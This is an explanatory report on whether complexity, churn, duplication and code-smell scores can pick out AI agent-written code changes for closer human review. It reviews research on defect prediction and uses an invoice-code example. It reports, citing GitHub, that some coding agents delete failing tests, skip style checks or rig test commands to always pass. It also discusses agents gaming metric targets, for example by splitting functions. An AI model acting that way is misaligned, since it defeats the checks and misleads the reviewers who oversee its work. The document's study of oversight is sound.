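# Code complexity and smell metrics as triggers for closer review of AI-written code

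## The proposal and the argument behind it

Code review is the practice of having a second programmer read a change to a program before the change takes effect. Software teams use it to catch mistakes, keep a design coherent and spread knowledge of the code. A growing share of changes comes from coding agents, which are AI systems, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin, that write, run and submit code with little step-by-step direction from a person. Because agents write code faster than people can read it, one proposed remedy is to have a program compute a few easily computed numbers from each change and to give the changes with bad numbers extra human attention.

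For decades, engineers have looked for trouble in code using cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of decision points in a piece of code plus one), duplication (the share of code that repeats other code), churn (how much code people add, delete or alter) and code smells (recognisable patterns, such as an overlong method, that suggest poor design without being bugs). Each is an indicator, a number that a tool can compute from the code or its version history without running the code. Teams have used these indicators to choose which old files to clean up, and the proposal is to use them to choose which machine-written changes a person reads closely.

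### How a change reaches users

A developer gives an agent a task, such as fixing a faulty search page. The agent reads through the project's files, edits some of them, often runs the tests and tries again if they fail, and then submits its edits as one unit. The code-hosting site GitHub calls this unit a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff.

Submitting a change triggers continuous integration (CI), a batch of automated checks that build the program, run its tests and scan for style violations. An AI reviewer often comments as well. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they review (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). A human reviewer, chosen by the author or a routing tool, then reads the edits, comments on particular lines, and approves the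 change, rejects it or asks for another round. An approved change merges into the shared code.

Human review is one of several safeguards. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) reports that code at Meta goes through peer review, in-house user testing, automated tests and canary tests (trial releases on a small scale) before deployment, and that engineers then watch the logs for problems. Tests or monitoring may therefore catch a bug that a reviewer misses. But tests cover only behaviour that someone thought to test, while a reviewer can also ask whether the change solves the right problem.

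Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace with writing more by luck than by design, because experienced engineers could read a junior colleague's code in less time than the colleague took to write it. With agents, this is no longer true. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, have cumulatively increased commits (saved sets of edits) by 180% but releases by only 30%, and attributes the gap to human bottlenecks. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, place the bottleneck in review. They compared 718 firms that adopted the tools at different times and found that with agents, reviews take longer, draw more comments and more often end in a request for revisions. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?*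 that agents account for over 80% of the recent growth in changes per developer at Meta.

Reviewers report the same problem. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% said that keeping up with the volume had become harder since AI-assisted writing arrived, and 22% said easier. Sixty percent said oversized changes had become more common, and 13% said less common. Another question found that 47% now more often review less thoroughly than they want to. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery, though a vendor of AI review tools sponsored that survey, according to *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026).

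AI reviewers have not absorbed the review load so far. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but no measure of AI review use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because overloaded people are the first to turn to the tools.

Much agent-written code on public projects already merges with little visible human reading. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written changes on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the changes that did have a review, 59% were reviewed only by AI. In projects that also supplied human-written changes for comparison, agents' changes were slightly more likely than human ones to have a review (71% against 65%), but much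 less likely to be reviewed by humans alone (8% of reviewed changes against 25%). Some changes with no recorded review may still have been read, since a developer may read an agent's work before submitting it.

Reviewers can also no longer use an author's track record to help decide how closely to read a change, as they did when they skimmed a careful colleague's work. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because nobody can tell how much attention the nominal author gave it. A number computed from the code itself is attractive largely as a replacement for that cue.

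### Levels of scrutiny, and three uses of a score

Code changes can receive different levels of scrutiny. At the lowest level, a change merges automatically once the checks pass. At the next level, one ordinary reviewer examines it, and above that, a specialist does, such as the owner of the affected subsystem or a security engineer. At the highest level, the change is blocked until its author explains, splits or withdraws it. Intermediate forms also exist. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google whose reviewers approve a change on condition that its tests pass, which avoids a twelve-hour wait between time zones.

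Some organisations want the same level of human review for every change. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every change. Sorting changes by indicator makes sense only for policies between these two extremes. In GitHub's 2026 guide, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, reviewers sort changes manually. They spend the first minute or two classifying a change as narrow or complex, then use that classification to decide how deeply to review it.

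A team can use a score in this process in three ways. Suppose the team sets its complexity limit at 10 and an agent submits a function that measures 14. If the limit is a *trigger*, the change goes to closer human review, and the reviewer may well approve it unchanged. If the limit is a *gate*, the change cannot merge until the function meets the limit or somebody grants an exception. If the score is used as *feedback*, the agent receives it and rewrites the function before any person sees it.

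A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time if the metric is a trigger for review, and forces a rewrite of sound code if it is a gate. Using the metric as feedback to the agent takes only computing time, but it also gives the agent a target, and code can score well without being good.

### Four reasons to look closer

"Needs closer scrutiny" can mean at least four things. The most obvious is that the change probably contains a bug. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues recalled an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone views mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. GitHub lists typical bugs that pass every test, such as off-by-one errors in pagination or a missing permission check on a path that no test reaches.

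A change can also work but be hard to maintain. Agents often write a new helper function when the project already has one, and later agents find the duplicate and copy it.

Review effort is another separate concern. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and distinguish reviewability from correctness. A correct change may be hard to review if it arrives without a rationale, test evidence or an identifiable owner, and reviewers then defer it, route it elsewhere, audit it or reject it. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a trigger called "Circuit Breaker" to predict review effort, not bugs. It uses facts known at submission, such as lines added, files touched and length of description, to predict which agent-written changes will fall in the top fifth by number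 of reviews and comments.

The last reason is that the agent cut corners or hid something. GitHub warns in its guide that when checks fail, some agents delete the failing tests, skip the style scan, or alter a test command so that it always reports success. It advises stopping whenever a change weakens the checks, until someone justifies the change.

An indicator may serve one of these purposes and fail another. Each permission check is a decision point, so code that is missing one has a cyclomatic complexity one lower than the correct version. Disabling a test can take a single line and barely register as churn, while renaming a function across two hundred files produces enormous churn and may be harmless. Dao and colleagues designed their model for review cost, and even for that purpose it missed small, safe-looking changes that stalled once a reviewer asked for something subjective.

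### From complexity to code decay

The classic indicators were all designed for purposes other than sorting incoming changes. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) wanted to identify modules that would be hard to test or maintain. The usual practice was to limit module length, but McCabe pointed out that a fifty-line program made of 25 consecutive IF-THEN statements can have 33.5 million (2^25) distinct paths, so he counted independent paths instead. His limit of 10 was what would now be called a gate, because programmers on the projects he advised had to split or redo any module above it. He called the limit "reasonable, but not magical" and made an exception for long lists of parallel cases.

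McCabe had little evidence on reliability. He measured 24 subroutines from a graphics system and found complexity values as high as 64. His ranking of them by complexity closely matched the team's ranking by reliability. But the team had picked those routines because they were troublesome, so the match is weak evidence about ordinary code.

Martin Fowler's 1999 book *Refactoring* introduced code smells in a chapter, written with Kent Beck, on when to restructure working code. Beck and Fowler declined to set thresholds because "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition". They offered smells as prompts for someone already reading the code. The present proposal would instead use the smell count to decide whether anyone reads it.

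Eick, Graves and colleagues (1999), in *Does Code Decay?*, defined code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, as judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. They studied fifteen years of change history from a telephone switching system with some 100 million lines of code and more than 10,000 developers. Borrowing from medicine, they separated symptoms of decay (bloated code, frequent changes, a history of faults, changes that spread across many files) from risk factors such as size, age and inexperienced developers.

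Two of their cautions apply to the proposal. First, decay and bugs are different conditions, because code can be correct and still decayed. Second, standard complexity measures capture how complex the code is but don't account for how complex the task requires it to be, so a good solution to a hard problem can score as badly as a clumsy solution to an easy one.

*Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, a companion study by Graves, Karr and colleagues, linked decay more closely to bugs. It measured decay by counting the faults in each module over a period, and found that the history of changes was generally more useful for predicting faults than measurements of the code itself. Estimating where bugs are from such indicators is called defect prediction.

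### Hits, misses and false alarms

Judging such predictions takes four terms. Imagine 1,000 changes, of which 20 would cause harm, and a trigger that flags 100.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 892 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all changes that cause harm, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged changes that are harmful, here 12 in 100, or 12%. *Recall* is the share of harmful changes that the trigger flags, here 12 in 20, or 60%. A reviewer would see about seven false alarms for every harmful change, and the trigger would miss eight harmful changes.

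All three figures describe one threshold or one set of changes. *AUC* (area under the curve) describes the score's ranking as a whole. It is the fraction of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless change (19,600 pairs here) in which the harmful change has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A trigger can have a high AUC but poor precision, because AUC ignores the base rate. If the trigger in the table were just as good at telling harmful changes from harmless ones, but only 2 changes in 1,000 were harmful, its precision would drop from 12% to about 1%. Dao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.96 for their Circuit Breaker, and reviewers who read only the top fifth of its ranking would catch 69% of the high-effort changes. But high-effort changes are common in their study because they defined them as the top fifth by effort. Serious production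 failures are rarer, so a trigger with the same AUC would raise far more false alarms for each failure it caught.

### The argument in five premises

Most of the research is about bugs, so the argument for the proposal is easiest to state for bugs. The argument depends on all five of these premises.

1. **The indicators correlate with defects beyond what size alone tells.** Longer code has more branches and also more places to go wrong. If complexity adds nothing to a line count, a team can count lines. There is reason to check: Mockus and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that better smell scores may not go with any saving in effort once total code size enters the comparison.

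2. **The association holds for agent-written code.** Eick and colleagues traced decay partly to time pressure, low morale and programmers who did not understand the code they were changing. Messy code was a trace of those conditions. An agent can misunderstand a system just as badly and still produce tidy, well-formatted code.

3. **A score built on the indicators can pick out the right changes at submission.** A difference between the *average* buggy change and the average sound one is not enough. The score has to rank individual changes, before anyone has read them, well enough that a small number of extra reviews catches a large part of the harm.

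4. **The extra reviews prevent more harm than they cost.** A flag does nothing unless the reviewer then finds the problem, and the hours come out of other work. Boonstra describes "approval fatigue", in which developers facing a constant stream of requests start clicking "Approve" by reflex. A trigger that fires too often could feed it.

5. **The scores keep their meaning once agents work against them.** This need not involve any intent to deceive. If an agent receives the score as feedback, or if its training rewards changes that merge without trouble, whatever lowers the score pays off. Splitting one function in two can bring both halves under a complexity limit of 10, whether or not the code has become any easier to understand.

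## What complexity, duplication, churn and smell scores measure

All five premises are about numbers that a person can compute by hand on a small enough example. Suppose a web application stores customers' invoices, and the invoice code is in one 600-line file. A coding agent submits two changes to that file, and both pass every test.

Change A adds a 60-line function that turns a list of invoices into spreadsheet rows. Its 11 decision points are a loop over the invoices and, directly inside the loop, ten `if` statements that handle cases such as missing dates and foreign currencies. The agent copied 24 of the 60 lines from another file in the project. The function works and does no harm.

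Change B deletes two lines. They come from the function that sends a customer the PDF of an invoice, which looks like this before the change:

```python
def download_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
        return not_found()
    if not user.may_view(invoice):
        return forbidden()
    if invoice.is_draft:
        return preview(invoice)
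    return pdf(invoice)
```

The agent removes the `may_view` check and the `forbidden()` line beneath it. Any customer can then see another customer's invoice by entering its number.

### Cyclomatic complexity

Cyclomatic complexity treats a function as a graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through from top to bottom, and each edge is a route from the end of one block to the start of another. For a graph with *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* separate pieces (connected components), McCabe defines the complexity as

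*v* = *e* − *n* + 2*p*

For a single function, *p* is 1.

The download function has eight nodes: three tests (the first includes the line that looks up the invoice), four return statements and a common exit. Two edges leave each test, one for each outcome, and one edge runs from each return to the exit. That makes ten edges, so *v* = 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. Change B removes one test and one return, which leaves seven edges and six nodes, so *v* = 7 − 6 + 2 = 3.

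A single function's cyclomatic complexity always equals its number of decision points plus one, so in practice nobody needs to draw the graph. Change A's function has 11 decision points, so its complexity is 12.

McCabe's complexity score, usually described as "the number of independent paths", counts the smallest set of paths from which all the others follow by addition and subtraction. It doesn't count every path, because a function with a loop may have infinitely many. Take a function with a single loop and a complexity of 2. One basic path skips the loop and the other goes round it once. A run that goes round five times adds no independent path, because it uses each edge exactly as often as five copies of the second path minus four copies of the first. For the same reason, McCabe's fifty-line program has 33.5 million paths but a complexity of only 26.

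Statements that do not branch do not affect the complexity score. If the agent had used the wrong tax rate in every row of the spreadsheet, Change A's function would still score 12.

The *p* in the formula matters when someone measures several functions together. McCabe's example is a main program with two subroutines, which together have 13 edges, 13 nodes and three pieces, so *v* = 13 − 13 + 2 × 3 = 6, the sum of the three separate values. So splitting one function into two typically raises the total by one, even though the larger of the two scores lower than the original.

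Tools grade complexity scores against a scale. Radon, a popular Python tool, gives complexities of 1 to 5 an A, 6 to 10 a B and 11 to 20 a C, down to an F for anything above 40, according to *CRScore* (2024). Radon labels a C "slightly complex block", but *CRScore* treats a C or worse as a code smell. Change A's function gets a C. The download function gets an A both before and after the permission check is removed.

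### Cognitive complexity

McCabe's cyclomatic complexity counts every branch equally, however deeply it is nested. Sonar, the company behind the code checker SonarQube, developed an alternative called cognitive complexity that penalises nesting. Campbell argues in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* that cyclomatic complexity is a good estimate of how many tests a function needs but a poor estimate of how hard it is to follow.

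Cognitive complexity adds a point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow, adds more when breaks are nested, and ignores shorthand that makes code easier to read. LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, a C++ check that follows Sonar's specification, lists the exact increments. A loop, an `if` or a `switch` adds one point plus one for every level of nesting around it. An `else` or a run of `and` or `or` operators adds one point regardless of nesting.

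Campbell compares two short functions that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4 but differ in cognitive complexity. The first adds up prime numbers with a loop inside a loop, a test inside that, and a jump back to the outer loop. Its cognitive complexity is 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7. The second uses a `switch` to turn 1 into "one", 2 into "a couple" and anything else into "lots", and its cognitive complexity is 1.

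That last figure is open to dispute. In McCabe's paper, a choice among *N* cases adds *N* − 1, which would give the `switch` function a 3, but Campbell also counts the default case. She also says that Sonar's own "cyclomatic complexity" rules had until then mixed in a different measure. So a limit of 10 means slightly different things in different tools, and a team that changes tools will probably see some functions cross the limit even though nobody edited them.

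Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity can differ widely. Eleven `if` statements have a cyclomatic complexity of 12 whether they are in a row or nested, but their cognitive complexity is 11 in a row and 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 when each is inside the previous one. Change A's function has a cognitive complexity of 21, with one point for the loop and two for each of the ten tests inside it. LLVM's check flags functions above 25 by default, so Change A would pass. The download function goes from 3 to 2.

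Cognitive complexity is a better guess at the effort of reading a function, which matters for a trigger meant to predict review effort.

### Duplication

A clone detector is a program that searches code for copies. The simplest kind strips out comments and spacing, slides a window of, say, ten lines down every file, and computes a short fingerprint of the text in each window. Identical text has identical fingerprints, so the detector only has to look for repeated fingerprints. The 24 copied lines in Change A produce 15 matching windows in a row (lines 1 to 10, lines 2 to 11, and so on), and the detector joins them into one 24-line clone.

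This search would miss a copy with new variable names. Many detectors therefore replace every name with the same placeholder before comparing code. `total = price * quantity` and `cost = rate * hours` both become `NAME = NAME * NAME`, so they match. This also produces some false matches between unrelated code that happens to have the same shape.

Copies that have been edited internally are harder to detect, because a single inserted line prevents every window that contains it from matching. To find these near copies, a detector compares larger units, such as whole functions or the tree structure that a compiler builds from them. It calculates the proportion that two units share and reports pairs above a set limit.

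None of these methods detects two functions that do the same job with different code, so a clone detector may miss a redundant helper function that an agent wrote from scratch.

Duplication is usually summarized as the number of cloned lines divided by the total number of lines. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as one part of its verbosity score. It also scores structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. For a single change, the duplication figure depends heavily on which total is used. The copied lines make up 40% of what Change A adds (24 of 60) but only 3.6% of the file afterwards (24 of 660, if the file had no clones before). A rule with a 10% threshold would flag the change if it counted only added lines, but not if it counted the whole file. Change B adds no lines, so it cannot add a clone.

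### Churn and spread

Absolute churn is the total number of lines added, deleted and modified, which version-control tools get by comparing the old text with the new. Change A has a churn of 60 lines and Change B a churn of 2. Because these tools compare text, re-indenting a file can count as hundreds of changed lines even though the program behaves as before.

Nagappan and Ball, in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, proposed dividing churn by a measure such as the size of the component or the length of time over which the changes took place. The simplest relative churn is changed lines divided by file size. Change A comes to 60/600, or 10%, and Change B to 2/600, or about 0.33%. But a large change can score as low as a small one if its file is large enough. If the agent had added the same spreadsheet function to an 18,000-line file, Change A's relative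 churn would also have been about 0.33%.

Nagappan and Ball measured churn across all the changes to Windows Server 2003 between its release and its first service pack, according to O'Reilly's *Code Churn*. In that data, a component with high churn is one that people kept returning to over a long period. A single submission may show high churn simply because the agent wrote a lot at once, so evidence about long-term churn does not necessarily apply to it.

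A related indicator is how widely a change spreads. Reviewers can count the files, folders or subsystems it touches, or calculate its entropy, which also reflects how evenly the edits are spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of changed lines that are in file *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. A 100-line change with 25 lines in each of four files has an entropy of 2. If 97 of the lines are in one file and one is in each of the other three, the entropy is about 0.24. Changes A and B each touch one file, so both have an entropy of zero.

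### Smell detectors

Automatic smell detectors need the thresholds that Beck and Fowler declined to set, and most of them apply fixed limits to the measures above.

*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) lists the default thresholds of CodeScene, a code analysis tool sold by the company of the same name, where Borg works. The tool reports a Complex Method when cyclomatic complexity reaches 9, a Large Method when a function reaches 70 lines, and deep nesting at four or more levels. It reports duplication when functions in the same file share at least ten lines and are at least 75% similar.

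Change A triggers the first of these rules, with a complexity of 12. At 60 lines it is too short to be a Large Method, and its nesting is only two levels deep. The duplication rule probably doesn't apply either, because the copied lines come from another file and make up less than half of the new function. Another rule, Bumpy Road, flags functions that contain two or more separate chunks of nested logic. Whether ten tests inside one loop qualify depends on how the tool divides them. Change B's function is well within all of these limits.

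Some smells need several measurements at once. CodeScene's *Code Health* says the tool combines length, complexity, nesting and a score for how central a function is to detect a Brain Method, a function that does too much of a file's work. Another detector, JCodeOdor, requires both high length and high complexity. Its developers set "high" from the distribution of the measurements across 74 existing programs, according to *Improving Change Prediction Models with Code Smell-Related Information* (2019). Such a threshold identifies unusual code, but showing that the code is also worse requires separate evidence.

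Thresholds also mean that a small change can trigger a warning. A function with a complexity of 8 has no smell, but adding one more `if` gives it one. Teams can change the threshold, and CodeScene gives the example of a team that finds a complexity of 12 "perfectly fine" in certain parts of its code. With that setting, the one clear warning about Change A would disappear. In its guide to customising the rules, CodeScene advises restraint because broad overrides "can make code appear healthier without improving its maintainability".

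"Code smell" also means different things in different products. SonarQube has about 550 default rules for Java and sorts their findings into bugs, security vulnerabilities and smells. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) applied these rules to Java programs written by five language models, and smells made up 90% to 93% of the findings. Only 3% to 8% of those smells concerned complexity. Unused or redundant code accounted for 15% to 43%, and much of the rest concerned matters such as outdated library calls and the visibility of variables. SonarQube and CodeScene smell counts are therefore separate indicators, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

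Smells can also be very common. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) ran CodeScene on 5,000 short programming-contest solutions and found 3,572 Complex Methods and 4,901 Bumpy Roads. The sample deliberately included many low-scoring programs, so the rate in ordinary code is likely to be lower, but a trigger that fires on any smell could still easily flag a large share of changes.

### From smells to a Code Health score

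CodeScene's Code Health metric combines the smells found in a file into one score. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) explains that a file with no smells scores 10 and that each smell lowers the score towards 1, which only the very worst files approach. CodeScene looks for at least 25 smells, with some variation between languages. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) gives the bands that users see: 9 or more is healthy, 4 to 9 is a warning and below 4 is an alert.

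A smell's effect on the score depends on its severity and on a weight, which a team can lower from 1 to 0.5 to halve the effect or to 0 to switch the rule off. CodeScene's documentation does not give a formula for the size of each deduction, so the definitions alone are not enough to calculate Change A's effect. Hagatulah and colleagues logged two sessions that give a rough idea of the scale. In one, an agent's edit introduced two complexity smells, and the file's score fell from 8.95 to 7.83. In the other, a file that still had the smell Primitive Obsession (too many plain numbers and strings where the program should define its own types) scored 9.68, so that smell lowered the score by at most about a third of a point.

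If the invoice file starts with a score of 10, Change A lowers it, perhaps to somewhere in the nines, which would still count as healthy. Change B leaves the score at 10. If the file already had smells, deleting a branch could raise its score but not lower it.

CodeScene scores a whole project by averaging its files' scores, weighted by number of lines. In an example from its documentation, a 5,000-line file scores 2, and two files of 100 and 10 lines each score a perfect 10. The plain average is 7.3, but the weighted average is about 2.2, which describes the project much better. However, a small change to a large project barely affects the weighted average. In a project of 100,000 lines, a one-point drop in the score of the 660-line invoice file would lower the average by less than 0.01. A project-wide score is therefore useful for watching a trend over months, but nearly useless for deciding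 whether a single submission needs closer review.

### The file, the change and their history

A team can apply most of these measures either to a file's current state or to how much an edit changes it. For example, if an old file has a low Code Health score of 3, a rule based on its current score would flag every edit, including a corrected spelling mistake. A rule based on the change in score would let the spelling correction through, but it would also let through a risky edit that didn't lower the score.

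Most early defect prediction models scored files. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues objected that after a file is flagged as risky, developers still spend considerable time finding the part that needs review. They proposed scoring each change instead. CodeScene now supports both approaches, ranking existing files and running a "delta analysis" on each pull request. The company says teams can use this analysis as input to the review or as a gate.

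The state of the file doesn't show which of Changes A and B needs closer review. If the 600 lines hold 40 functions with an average complexity of 3, Change A raises the average to 3.2 and Change B lowers it to just under 3. Both are below 4, the average at which CodeScene starts reporting a file for its overall complexity. The difference in total complexity, +12 for Change A and −1 for Change B, separates the two clearly but ranks them in the wrong order.

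Before-and-after differences can hide large changes because they record only the net result. A 1998 paper by Sebastian Elbaum and colleagues, quoted in yegor256's *Code Churn*, points out that if developers replace several modules with new ones of about equal complexity, the difference is close to zero. If an agent replaced all 600 lines of the invoice file with 600 new lines of the same complexity, the complexity difference would be 0 and the churn would be 1,200. Churn is the better warning in that case, because a team that watches complexity alone would miss the rewrite.

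Indicators also differ in whether they come from the code or from its history. Complexity and duplication can be measured from the current text alone. Churn over past months, the number of people who have edited a file and its record of earlier faults require version history, which a file that an agent created this morning doesn't have. Code Health uses both kinds of indicator. Most of its factors describe the code, but CodeScene's *How is Code Health Calculated?* also lists congestion (many developers working on the same code at once) and complex code whose author has left the company. It defines duplication as repeated logic that people have changed together in a predictable way. By that definition, the 24 lines that Change A copied cannot count as duplication yet, because nobody has had time to change both copies.

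If the invoice file has produced many bugs, a team might have a person closely read every change to it. That rule would send Change B to a reviewer, but it would also send Change A and every spelling correction to the file. History can't separate Change A from Change B because both touch the same file and come from the same agent. The amount of extra reading would depend on how often the file changes.

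### The two changes side by side

| Indicator | Change A (harmless) | Change B (exposes invoices) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity of the function | 12 | 4 before, 3 after |
| Cognitive complexity of the function | 21 | 3 before, 2 after |
| Copied lines added | 24 | 0 |
| Absolute churn | 60 lines | 2 lines |
| Relative churn | 10% | 0.33% |
| Files touched | 1 | 1 |
| New CodeScene smells | Complex Method | none |
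| Code Health of the file | falls | does not fall |

Change A looks worse than Change B on every row except the number of files, which is the same for both. McCabe's limit of 10, Radon's C grade and CodeScene's limit of 9 would each trigger closer review of Change A but not of Change B.

A stricter threshold does not fix this. A team would have to flag every change of two lines or more to catch Change B by its churn, or every function with a complexity of 3 to catch it by complexity. Either rule would flag nearly everything, including Change A. A rule that flags drops in complexity would catch Change B, but also every successful simplification. If a later change restored the permission check, the function's complexity would rise from 3 to 4, so the corrected code would score slightly worse.

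A team that wants reviewers to protect maintainability might find the flag on Change A useful, because the copied lines may well cause trouble when somebody corrects one copy and forgets the other. But if the goal is to prevent harm to customers, the team has used a reviewer's time on the wrong change. The example can't show how often this happens, since its numbers were chosen to illustrate the mechanism.

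The indicators contain no information about the purpose of a line. If the agent had deleted the two lines about drafts instead of the two about permission, complexity would still have gone from 4 to 3, churn would still have been 2, and every other number in the table would have been the same. The damage, though, would have been a few customers receiving unfinished invoices. Change B is a privacy breach because of what `may_view` means and who is supposed to see an invoice, and neither affects the structure of the code or the size of the edit. A test that logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice would expose Change B immediately. A reviewer who spent a few seconds reading the two deleted lines would probably catch it too.

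## Whether the scores predict defects in human-written code

For decades, researchers have studied how often a bad score goes with a bug in human-written code. They usually take a system with a known record of bugs, compute indicators for each file or change, and check whether those with high scores had more bugs. Often they did, but Premise 1 also requires the indicators to predict bugs better than a plain line count does.

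### Churn in Windows

The best-known positive result is about churn. Nagappan and Ball studied 2,465 binaries (compiled program files) from Windows Server 2003, built from 45 million lines of code. They tried to use each binary's churn to explain its defect density (defects per thousand lines).

A statistical model built on raw totals, such as the number of lines changed, accounted for 5% of the variation in defect density, while a model built on eight ratios, such as changed lines divided by total lines, accounted for 81%. After being fitted to two thirds of the binaries, the ratio model ranked the remaining third by defect density in an order very close to the real one (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect).

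However, the ratios may seem to predict defects better than they do, because relative churn and defect density are both divided by size. Suppose three binaries each have 10 defects and 100 changed lines, but their total sizes are 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 lines. Their relative churn is 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and their defect densities are 10, 1 and 0.1 per thousand lines. The two measures correlate perfectly, even though all three binaries have the same number of changed lines and defects.

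The correlations in the Windows data are consistent with this worry. Four of the eight ratios divide by total lines or number of files, and their rank correlations with defect density run from 0.73 to 0.88. The other four, which divide by something else, such as the number of edits, have correlations from 0.26 to 0.37. This doesn't prove that the result is an artefact, since the share of a binary that people rewrote could well be what matters. But using defect density also puts the raw totals at a disadvantage, because a count of changed lines is unlikely to track defects divided by size. A fairer test would compare total churn with total defects.

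The average binary also had about 18,000 lines, so a reviewer would have a lot to read even with a perfect ranking of binaries.

### Predicting defects change by change

Kamei and colleagues studied individual changes, which is much closer to what a trigger would have to do. They collected more than 250,000 changes from six open-source projects, including Mozilla and PostgreSQL, and five commercial ones. For each change they recorded 14 facts, covering how widely it spread, how many lines it added and deleted, whether it fixed a bug, the history of the files it touched, and the author's experience. None of these facts concerns complexity, duplication or smells, so one of the main studies in favour of scoring changes is evidence only for churn, spread and history.

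The model estimated the probability that each change would cause a defect and flagged those above 50%. On average, it caught 64% of the defect-causing changes, and 34% of the changes it flagged caused a defect. The average AUC was 0.73. In the open-source projects, developers made 9.4 changes on a typical day, and 1.9 of them would cause a defect. The model flagged 3.4 changes and was right about 1.3 of them. Most teams could tolerate two false alarms a day, but that figure depends on one in five changes causing a defect. In a commercial telephone switching system where only about 2.5% of changes caused failures, precision was very low.

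Kamei and colleagues then asked how much reading the predictions would save. They assumed that reviewers could read 20% of all changed lines and would start with the changes that had the highest predicted risk. These reviewers would have found only 5% of the defect-causing changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, compared with 20% if they had read changes in random order. Large changes are individually riskier, so they rank near the top of the list, and a few of them use up all the lines reviewers can read.

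Ranking by predicted risk *per changed line* worked much better. With the same budget, reviewers would have found 28% of the defect-causing changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones. The average, 35%, is the figure people usually quote from the study. However, the ranking favours small changes, so 20% of the lines may include far more than 20% of the changes, and a line count ignores the time a reviewer needs to get into each one. In Mozilla, the ranking did worse than random order at every budget tested.

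The proposal to send changes with bad scores to a human reviewer looks more like the ranking that failed. A trigger based on high churn selects big changes, which each cause more defects but also take the longest to read. If reviewer time is limited, the team may do better to review small changes to risky parts of the code.

The study's results probably look better than a live trigger's would, for two reasons. Kamei and colleagues tested the model by splitting each project's changes into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine, so the model often learned from changes made after the ones it was predicting. They also gave every defect the same weight, so a misaligned button counts as much as a data leak. Defect-causing changes that touched few files were among those the model was most likely to miss. Change B is this kind of change, since it deletes two lines from one file.

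A new project has no defect record to train a model on, so it has to use one trained on other projects. Kamei, McIntosh and Hassan (2015) found that these models tend to do best when somebody has chosen the training data carefully. A large company can avoid the problem by training on its own incidents, as Meta does for its Diff Risk Score, a model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious production failure.

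### How researchers decide which change caused a bug

These figures all depend on knowing which changes caused defects. Nobody records that when a change is submitted, so researchers work it out afterwards, usually with a method called SZZ after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. As Kamei and colleagues describe it, SZZ first searches the descriptions of changes for words such as "fixed" or for a bug number. It then looks up the number in the project's bug tracker to confirm that the change was a fix. Finally, it compares the code before and after the fix to find the lines that the fix altered, and labels the last change to each of those lines before the fix as the cause of the defect.

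Suppose the spreadsheet function in Change A had used the wrong tax rate. When a developer corrects the line, SZZ traces the old line back to Change A and correctly labels that change as the source of the bug. But the fix for Change B only restores the two deleted lines, so SZZ has no old line to trace, and Change B would be recorded as harmless. The same happens whenever a fix only adds something that was missing, such as a permission check, so research based on SZZ undercounts some of the bugs that a reviewer would most want to catch.

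SZZ also labels some harmless changes as the source of a bug. If someone re-indented a faulty line after the bug appeared, SZZ attributes the bug to the re-indenting. If a developer renames a variable while fixing a bug, SZZ traces the renamed lines too. Conversely, SZZ labels a change as harmless if nobody has yet found the bug it introduced.

The rules for labelling changes as defect-causing can greatly affect how many get the label. Kamei and colleagues labelled 5% of Mozilla's changes as defect-causing, while an earlier study by Kim and colleagues labelled 29.9%. Kamei and colleagues accepted a fix only if they could match it to a bug report, which Kim and colleagues didn't require. The earlier study also used only a few hundred changes from each project, so the sample may account for some of the gap. Because precision depends on the base rate, a model that flags 64% of harmful changes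 and 32% of harmless ones would have a precision of 46% if 29.9% of changes are harmful, but only about 10% if 5% are.

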